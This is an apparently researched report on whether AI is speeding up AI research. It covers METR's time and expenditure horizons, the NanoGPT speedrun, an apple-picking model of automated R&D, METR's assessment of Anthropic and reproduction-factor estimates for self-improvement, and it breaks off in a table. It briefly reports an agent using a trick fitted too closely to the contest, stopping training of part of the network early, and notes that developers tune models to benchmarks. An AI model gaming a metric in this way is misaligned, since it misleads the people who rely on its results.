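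## What do tests of AI research skill predict?

A company's own records mix the effect of better models with changes in its staff's tasks and its supply of chips. A controlled test gives every model the same task and budget, and people can attempt the task too. But it works only for tasks that someone can score.

### From RE-Bench to its successors

METR's RE-Bench (2024) has seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster without changing its results. With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. OpenAI's MLE-bench (2024) consists of 75 past competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. In OpenAI's PaperBench (2025), agents try to reproduce the results of 20 research papers. As on RE-Bench,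 they did better than people when given little time but worse when given more.

RE-Bench is now part of a larger collection of METR tasks. METR (2026) reports that by January 2026, even an expanded version of that collection had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. One likely reason is that developers can train models much more easily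 on problems whose answers a computer can check than on choosing a research direction.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

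probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^steepness)

A model has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a task as long as its horizon. If the steepness is 1, a model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds at 80 per cent of 3-hour tasks, so its 80 per cent horizon is 3 hours. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, and agents usually finish several times faster.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 196.5 days since 2019 and every 130.8 days since 2023. At the faster rate, the leading model would reach about 60 hours by December 2026.

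The tasks behind these estimates are too easy to measure such a model accurately. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and for many of the long ones METR has a rough guess instead of a measured time. When a model solves nearly every task, there are also few failures from which to estimate its limit. For Opus 4.6, the 95 per cent interval already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

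The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend could still be biased if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and recent progress would look slower. The choice of tasks also matters. When METR expanded its collection, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days.

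Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the horizon doubled at a constant rate, the underlying ability must have improved faster after models passed 30 minutes.

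Research inside companies is also messier than METR's self-contained tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to predict 80 per cent horizons, then compared the predictions with data on AI's performance inside OpenAI and Google. The predictions were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap depends on how Naam converted index scores to hours and on which tasks the companies' staff give to AI. But METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole result instead of by an automatic check.

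### What people and AI achieve per dollar

Time horizons leave the budget vague, which matters because some agents keep improving their work for as long as someone pays for more computation. They also don't count partial success. METR (2026) proposed a measure that avoids both problems. The *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an AI agent and people achieve the same improvement, with the agent ahead on smaller budgets and people ahead on larger ones.

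METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. From May 2024 to April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of their ideas also work at a much larger scale. The developers of the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 used one of them, Muon, to adjust the models' parameters during training.

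To estimate how much human work progress takes, METR interviewed two leading contestants. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 per cent faster, which works out at about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. METR also used a language model to estimate, from the code, the hours spent on every record. METR raised these estimates by 58 per cent because they were lower than the contestants' own. This gave about 16 hours for each 1 per cent, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

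Six models then worked on their own from the 78th record, a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of chips. Because training times vary by chance, METR re-ran every claimed improvement more than 40 times, and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. The other four models had expenditure horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 per cent faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1 per cent faster.

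An expenditure horizon of $3,300 equals 22 hours of human work at METR's hourly rate. People had put about 1,650 hours of work, worth $250,000, into the contest, so METR concluded that agents working alone had contributed very little.

The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. GPT-5.5 found a faster way to load the training data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". But the model also stopped training part of the network just before the target, a trick fitted too closely to this one contest.

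The human cost is the least certain part of the calculation, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| Assumed human cost of a 1 per cent gain | Expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 | Expenditure horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

At $1,000, even the ranking of the two models reverses. The gains of 1.5 and 1 per cent do not depend on this assumption, so they are more reliable, but they could still be unrepresentative. The 78th record already included some work by AI, which left less for the agents to find. On the other hand, the models' developers may have trained them on this contest, which would make them look better at new problems than they are.

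The agents also worked differently from people. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of most agents' costs. The two contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set 25 records between them, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". METR thinks a better set-up would make the agents cheaper without helping them find much larger improvements. But experiments on such a small model are cheap, so this is weak evidence about compute shortages at leading companies.

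Human progress in the contest has not become noticeably harder, since a 1 per cent gain took about as many hours of work when training took 1.5 minutes as when it took 3. In the Jones law, this would imply a β close to zero and a very large return to research effort. METR's estimates of people's hours are too rough to establish this pattern, and METR doubts that it would hold over a wider range.

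### Picking the low apples

Running an agent ten times does not bring ten times the improvement. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this with a robot that helps a person pick apples, which stand for possible improvements to an algorithm. The robot finds apples cheaply but reaches only the low branches, while the person can reach them all. If *q* is the share of apples within the robot's reach,

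share of apples left = q × e^(−P − B) + (1 − q) × e^(−P)

Here *P* and *B* are the amounts of searching by people and robots. Each equals the money spent times how fast a dollar's worth of that searching finds apples. Suppose the robot reaches 40 per cent of the apples and searches five times as fast per dollar as people do, and that *P* is 1 when a company spends $10,000 on people.

| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by robots alone |
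|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 90 per cent | 84 per cent |
| $2,000 | 82 per cent | 75 per cent |
| $4,400 | 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| $10,000 | 37 per cent | 60 per cent |
| $20,000 | 14 per cent | 60 per cent |

The expenditure horizon is $4,400, but the company should switch to people after spending about $2,000 on the robot, because beyond that point people pick more apples per extra dollar. By then the robot has picked a quarter of the apples, which people would have picked for about $2,900. The robot has saved the company only about $900, much less than one might expect from the expenditure horizon.

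After the switch, people pick the same fraction of the remaining apples per dollar as they would have without the robot. So each new AI model causes a single jump in progress, and then the old pace returns. In most other models of automated research, better AI raises the pace for as long as researchers use it.

Agents' successes so far mostly fit this picture. Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for two days on a small training program. It tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. These were mostly adjustments to settings, and together they brought an improvement of about 11 per cent. In the speedrun, four of the first 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR (2026) rated none of the four as deep, but found them similar to recent records by people. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, a problem people had missed for months.

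Shallow ideas can still combine to produce a large speed-up. By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas made training 21 times as fast, out of a total speed-up of 31 times. But many of them came from published research, so other people had already done the hard thinking.

The model's sharp ceiling is harder to confirm. In the July runs, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved by roughly the same amount each time spending doubled, up to thousands of dollars. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) lists this as a common pattern when models get more computation. Returns still fall quickly, but a company with a very large budget could keep buying improvements.

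Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimated that agents in March 2026 could advance well-studied optimisation problems by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work. Opus 4.8, a later model, advanced the speedrun by the equivalent of only 22 hours. This may reflect how thoroughly people had already optimised that program more than the abilities of agents in general.

### When the robot grows taller

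Self-improvement enters the model when the robot eats the apples and grows. A slightly taller robot reaches new apples, which make the next robot taller still. Its growth sustains itself if

new apples per step of height × height gained per apple > 1

Suppose one extra step of height brings 20 new apples within reach, and each apple adds 0.04 of a step to the next robot's height. The next robot then gains 0.8 of a step, the one after it gains 0.64, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero and total 4 steps. With 30 new apples per step, the gains are 1.2 steps, then 1.44, and they keep growing with each generation.

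This product acts as a reproduction factor, and it can change with the robot's height. A benchmark score measures how high the robot reaches now, but the product depends on how many apples hang just above that height and how much each one helps. A model could score badly on today's tests and be just short of a dense cluster of improvements, or score very well and have few improvements left to find.

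Cunningham and Shetty call the growing robot model a proof of concept. It leaves out the need for compute to run experiments and the possibility that human discoveries let an agent make improvements it couldn't make before. It also leaves out the help AI gives human researchers, which may currently matter more than AI's independent work.

### From a test score to the next model

If agents beat people at every budget, the two curves would never cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. If that happened across all of AI research, AI could make improvements at least as good as human researchers' for the same cost, which Cunningham and colleagues call "R&D automatability". Tests can show this for well-specified tasks, but METR's tests of judgement suggest that models are further from it on other tasks. Even complete automatability would not by itself make progress self-sustaining.

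Time horizons help estimate one part of the three-part condition, the elasticity of capability to efficiency. With a doubling time of 130.8 days, the horizon grows 6.9-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year and training compute 4.5-fold, their product grows 27-fold. Assuming that efficiency and training compute improve models equally, 1 per cent more efficiency lengthens the horizon by about 0.59 per cent.

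The tests do not measure how much research effort rises when the horizon lengthens. With a return to research effort of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of the horizon would have to triple research effort for acceleration to sustain itself. With Ho and Whitfill's 1.89, effort would have to rise about 1.9-fold. A model that can do tasks twice as long might raise effort that much if long tasks were the main thing holding researchers back, but it would add much less if they were mainly waiting for chips or for someone to decide what to try next.

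Companies can also weaken the link between scores and research by training models on problems that resemble the tests. Scores would then keep rising even while the kinds of research the tests leave out slowed work on the next model.

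## Has progress at a leading AI company sped up because of AI?

Tests of single models can't show whether a whole company is making faster progress, so METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. It published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Outsiders can partly check the first figure, but they mostly have to trust METR on the second.

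### What METR could see and publish

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used free credits for Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

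Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information "could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, which are needed to calculate a reproduction factor, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

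Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to interpret it.

METR disclosed two other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

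### A faster rise on Anthropic's index

The public part of the case relies on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, because release dates depend on decisions about when to sell a model as well as on the pace of research, and some models never went on sale.

From October 2025, AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa notes that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of the assumptions it tried fitted the data about equally well.

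A simplified benchmark shows why this assumption matters. Suppose a model solves every task up to a certain difficulty and none beyond it. To raise its score from 90 to 95 per cent, it has to solve another 5 per cent of the tasks. The extra ability this requires depends on how far apart the hardest tasks are in difficulty.

| How task difficulty is distributed | Ability needed to go from 90 to 95 per cent, relative to going from 50 to 55 |
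|---|---|
| Evenly | 1 |
| Normal distribution (bell curve) | 2.9 |
| Logistic distribution, with more extreme tasks | 3.7 |

The same scores can be consistent with either steady progress or a strong acceleration once models get close to the top of a benchmark. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, meaning the newest models solve most of the tasks.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so a scale based partly on those developers' models would measure Anthropic's progress less accurately.

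METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Given that range, it is much more certain that progress sped up than that it doubled.

### Models the public never used

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress. But the latest internal models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

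One of these models, known only as Model 2, appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, but Anthropic had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders who judge progress by product launches would miss such models, even though the company can already use them to develop the next ones.

Two of the internal models, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3, may add little evidence about the trend beyond what public models already provide. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that each has the same date as a public model and thinks this means that each pair came from the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the faster pace of 29 points a year.

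The index could also miss gains that matter for research. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an account of the company's August risk report, that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the AECI. On CoBench, an internal test of finding the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 per cent. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85 per cent. If CoBench is a good guide, a model can become considerably more useful to researchers while its AECI score hardly changes.

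### Was it just one big jump?

Mythos Preview was an unusually large improvement. Anthropic calculated that its earlier models had gained about 13.6 AECI points a year and that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released later, was only 1 point above the trend.

A single jump of that size can look like a lasting acceleration. Suppose models appear at regular intervals over a year, the underlying pace stays at 13.6 points a year, and scores jump by 5.8 points halfway through. A straight line fitted to that year's scores would have a slope of 22.3 points a year, 1.64 times the underlying pace. If scores continued to rise at the old rate, the apparent acceleration would fade as later models came out.

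Progress did not return to the old rate, at least among the internal models. METR found that the newest unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. dprkay, who initially expected a large jump and a moderate acceleration, agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit. But a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. On this reading, the lasting change is smaller than METR's 1.9 but still considerable.

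In a statement quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify behind the jump to human research rather than AI. It had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without significant help from the earlier, less capable models. The same article reports Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had enlarged or improved pretraining. Anthropic gave more detail to external reviewers but not to the public, so the public can't tell how much of the jump came from a larger training run. Kaplan later said that most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, but this doesn't settle the question because Mythos Preview could be an exception.

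If people were responsible for the jump, AI cannot have caused all the progress above the old trend since October 2025. This is compatible with METR's 80 per cent, which refers to the faster pace in October 2026 rather than the average over the preceding year. People may have produced Mythos Preview, which may then have helped them produce its successors. dprkay expects a fairly long delay before such help affects new models, which would make the scores from late 2026 more informative about AI's contribution than those from the spring.

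### The break date and the benchmarks

METR's result also depends on splitting the data at October 2025. If an analyst splits a noisy series where it seems to bend, the slopes will often differ even if the underlying trend never changed. This is a real danger here, because the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues gave many false alarms in simulations. METR also mentions an unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

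One safeguard is to choose the date by a fixed rule. In its April 2026 study of four capability measures, Epoch AI fitted a straight line and a line with one bend, and kept the bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the added complexity. Outsiders could apply this rule to the published AECI scores, though with few models the result may be unclear.

METR's baseline period makes the finding somewhat stronger. Epoch AI had already found that progress across developers sped up in about April 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it consists almost entirely of progress at that faster rate, and the rise after October 2025 is a further acceleration.

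That earlier acceleration is also a reason not to credit AI too readily. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that it began at least 18 months before coding models helped researchers much, which Popst dates to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-Codex. Popst suggests that companies were scaling up expensive new methods from very low starting levels, so the rapid gains may be temporary. By that dating, coding models began to help much at about METR's break date, but METR thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in the first months. Both accounts could be right about different periods.

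Tuning to benchmarks would also raise the AECI without an equal rise in general ability, but it could explain an acceleration only if Anthropic had started to tune its models more heavily than before. One of METR's explanations for the 1.4 figure suggests that Anthropic tunes less than its competitors, but that comparison doesn't show how Anthropic's own tuning changed over time. New benchmarks that the company had not seen during training would be a better test, especially if they included open-ended work.

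### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

Training compute was the easiest alternative explanation to test because METR had figures for each stage of training. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. Training runs could still have kept growing at a steady rate, but that would have contributed to steady progress rather than to the acceleration.

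Hiring is harder to rule out as a cause of the speed-up. METR examined Anthropic's headcount, and one researcher told it that hiring was probably the biggest reason. Another said that researchers used to skip some experiments because coding each idea took a day or two, and that with AI they now try far more of them. These accounts suggest that both new staff and AI mattered, but a few interviews can't show how much each contributed. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

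METR concluded that by October 2026 AI had become the main cause of the speed-up, accounting for roughly 80 per cent of it. METR calls this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons behind the estimate are redacted. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. According to Bot Mutiny, METR published no separate figures for AI's share at individual stages of model training.

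Experimental compute may explain part of the remaining disagreement. METR's confident statement is about training compute, whereas Tadepalli thinks growth in research compute may explain much of the acceleration. The check that Anthropic dropped might have helped by showing how much computing power went to capabilities work.

AI's own contribution is similarly ambiguous, since part of it may come from running more models on extra chips, which are an outside input. Even if AI's share is 80 per cent, the share from the feedback of better algorithms could be considerably smaller.

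For now, most of the benefit comes from AI that helps people. METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Anthropic's lower estimate in August

Anthropic had published a more cautious figure three months earlier. In its August 2026 risk report, which covered the period up to 15 July, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (reported by Benzinga in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

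The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That criticism is fair, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

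METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is when AI doubles the pace of progress. Both judgements can be true because Anthropic treats a doubling as only an early sign of danger.

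Part of the apparent conflict between METR's November estimate and Anthropic's August one comes from different comparisons. METR compares the current pace of progress with an earlier pace, while Anthropic compares it with the pace the company would have with the same staff and chips but no AI. If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the company would have reached a pace of 1.2 without AI. Its progress is then 2 ÷ 1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's central figures for October are thus consistent with AI making progress less than twice as fast.

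Anthropic's other published figures are in the same range. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Mowshowitz.

The August graph looked less dramatic than the company's description. The Opus models were on the old trend and Mythos was several months ahead, but Anthropic believed AI had not caused that jump. Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view that AI was making research much faster. Discoveries may have become harder to make, so that some of AI's help went into maintaining the old pace. The later internal models make this less puzzling, because their scores rise faster.

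### What a doubled pace would require of researchers

Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. The argument starts with how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work to double the whole company's pace.

If larger training runs contribute no more than before, better algorithms have to supply the entire increase. Redwood Research assumes that better algorithms accounted for two-thirds of the old pace. To double the total from 1 to 2, their contribution would have to rise from 0.67 to 1.67, so algorithmic progress would have to become 2.5 times as fast. If they accounted for half, it would have to become 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it.

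Cotra gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, close to Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. Progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. The required labour keeps increasing because faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra's best guess for October is roughly ten times as much labour, as if every researcher could do ten days' work in one.

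This is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls in October, they estimated on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR considered the polls very loose evidence, since staff voted with emoji reactions. The similarity is also weaker evidence because people's estimates of how much faster they work tend to overstate the gain in the value of their work.

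Estimates from earlier in the year were much lower. Kwa put the uplift from coding agents alone at 2.5 in the second quarter. Under Cotra's assumptions, including that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, that would make overall progress only about 1.4 times as fast. AI's help with other tasks, better models since the spring or more experimental compute could explain the gap between this figure and METR's central estimate, but the true acceleration could also be smaller than that estimate.

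The next table applies Cotra's method to the range of speeds that METR would not find surprising. It assumes that AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase and that algorithms accounted for two-thirds of the old pace. It leaves out the extra labour needed as discoveries get harder.

| Pace of progress relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Amount added by AI | Algorithmic progress needed, relative to the old pace | Researcher productivity needed |
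|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 11.6 |

At the low end of METR's range, the required productivity is below Kwa's estimate, and at the high end it is close to the 12-fold gain in the Slack polls. The range fits both a company whose AI is a very good tool and one whose AI has transformed the work, so we can't use it to determine which productivity estimate is right.

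The result surprised some of the people who had studied the question most closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised and thought that those who were had misjudged the trend. Greenblatt's forecast is consistent with Redwood Research's guess in April that Mythos Preview made AI progress about 18 per cent faster. If that guess and METR's central figures are both right, the speed-up from AI grew from about 18 to about 67 per cent in half a year. That is possible, given how quickly code output and the use of agents rose over the same period, but one of the two estimates could also be wrong.

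### Is the same thing happening elsewhere?

Greenblatt expects that AI is speeding up Anthropic more than OpenAI, because he thinks Anthropic's best internal models help engineers more. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog disagrees, judging from the public models. In the commenter's experience, OpenAI's models are better at difficult engineering and mathematics, while Claude works longer without stopping, which is more useful for routine tasks. Both views are based on impressions of the models rather than measurements of the companies' progress.

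OpenAI's own data also show that its models' ability to predict the company's code has been improving faster. This measure avoids the problem of tuning to public benchmarks, but separating AI's contribution from the effects of larger training runs or better-matched data would require records like those METR examined at Anthropic.

Combined growth across several companies can also speed up when no single company's growth does. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, using the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their total revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Meanwhile, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Total growth sped up because Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. An industry-wide capability trend could steepen in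 the same way when a company with a steeper trend takes the lead, so comparing companies requires a separate trend for each.

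## Do current estimates put the reproduction factor above one?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers on the three-part condition for self-sustaining acceleration and concluded that the feedback was too weak to meet it but was getting stronger. Their figures imply a reproduction factor of about 0.56, though plausible changes to the inputs give values from below 0.2 to about 1.2. METR later found that Anthropic had doubled its pace, but this does not show whether the true value is above one.

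### The September 2026 calibration

The calculation starts from a return to research effort of 1, because Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. The second input is the response of capability to efficiency, which is 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) each time efficiency grows by a factor of *e*. For the third, the extra research effort that comes from better AI, they found almost no evidence. They therefore worked out how large it would have to be:

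1 × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × 6.5 > 1

Each extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1 ÷ 6.5 = 0.154, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

To see how the actual figure compares, they looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed no uplift at the start, because studies from early 2025 had not clearly shown any, and for the end they used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in an informal poll. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point (ln 4 ÷ 16 = 0.087), which gives a reproduction factor of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

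Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's index places a few points above the Opus models of the time. If the true gap was 20 points, the reproduction factor would be 0.45.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to 4 times. The factor would be 0.21 over the first half and 0.91 over the second, but the average would still be 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues expect such a pattern because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

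The missing number can also be estimated without surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates, based on work from 2023, which imply that one extra ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. If companies divide their budgets well, multiplying this percentage by AI labour's share of research spending gives the rise in research effort. For research effort to rise by 15 per cent, AI labour would have to account for at least half of all research spending if the 30 per cent estimate is right, and essentially all of it if the 15 per cent estimate is right. No company has published this share.

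### Changing the inputs

The variations below are not from the paper. Each row changes only the inputs in its first column.

| Inputs | Return to research effort | Rise in effort per ECI point | Reproduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original calibration | 1 | 8.7 per cent | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 8.7 per cent | 1.18 |
| Labour is one-third of research effort | 1 | 2.9 per cent | 0.19 |
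| Both of these changes | 2.1 | 2.9 per cent | 0.39 |
| Uplift of 2 instead of 4 | 1 | 4.3 per cent | 0.28 |

The tenfold annual growth in efficiency is Anson Ho's best guess from February 2026. If research effort still only triples each year, it raises the return to ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or 2.1. But efficiency may be growing faster because companies are putting in more effort. If effort grew 3.7-fold a year, the factor would be back at one.

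The growth of the index provides another check on the tenfold figure. With a response of 6.5, tenfold efficiency growth alone adds 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the index has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so larger training runs would have contributed nothing. Threefold growth adds about 7 points, and training compute would have had to grow about 2.9-fold a year to supply the rest. The lower figure fits the industry as a whole better, unless training compute has grown much more slowly than outsiders believe. Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year on its own index is fast enough to be consistent with tenfold growth, but its research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold.

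Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that a fourfold gain for researchers does not quadruple research effort, and the third row corrects for this. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour is weighted at one-third, a fourfold gain raises effort only 1.6-fold. This correction is better supported than the tenfold efficiency growth, because the original calculation leaves out experimental compute when it converts uplift into effort.

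A sceptical calculation with the same model gave a similar result. In late September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a reproduction factor of 0.1 to 0.2. Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration, but METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, weakens that argument because it found a clear speed-up at the company.

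### What does a doubled pace add?

A steady reproduction factor *k* below one multiplies the growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). Doubled progress could therefore come from a steady factor of one half, or it could be the beginning of a runaway process. METR's central figures imply that AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, and a steady factor of 0.4 would be enough for that.

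Forecasters at the AI Futures Project infer almost the same speed-up, 1.7, from METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also consider a version of their model in which the speed-up was only 1.2 in May. A speed-up of 1.2 corresponds to a steady factor of 0.17, and 1.7 to a factor of 0.41, so in that version the feedback would have more than doubled in strength within half a year.

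These conversions assume that progress has settled at its new rate, which takes time. If progress is still speeding up, the factor could be higher. The next table shows how fast algorithmic progress would become within a year if feedback suddenly began at a constant strength. It assumes that efficiency was tripling each year before the feedback began, that the return to research effort is 1 (with λ and β both 1), and that outside inputs keep growing as before. In the last column, training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and the larger training runs also produce better AI researchers.

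| Reproduction factor | Pace after a year, if only better algorithms improve AI researchers | Pace after a year, if larger training runs improve them too |
|---|---|---|
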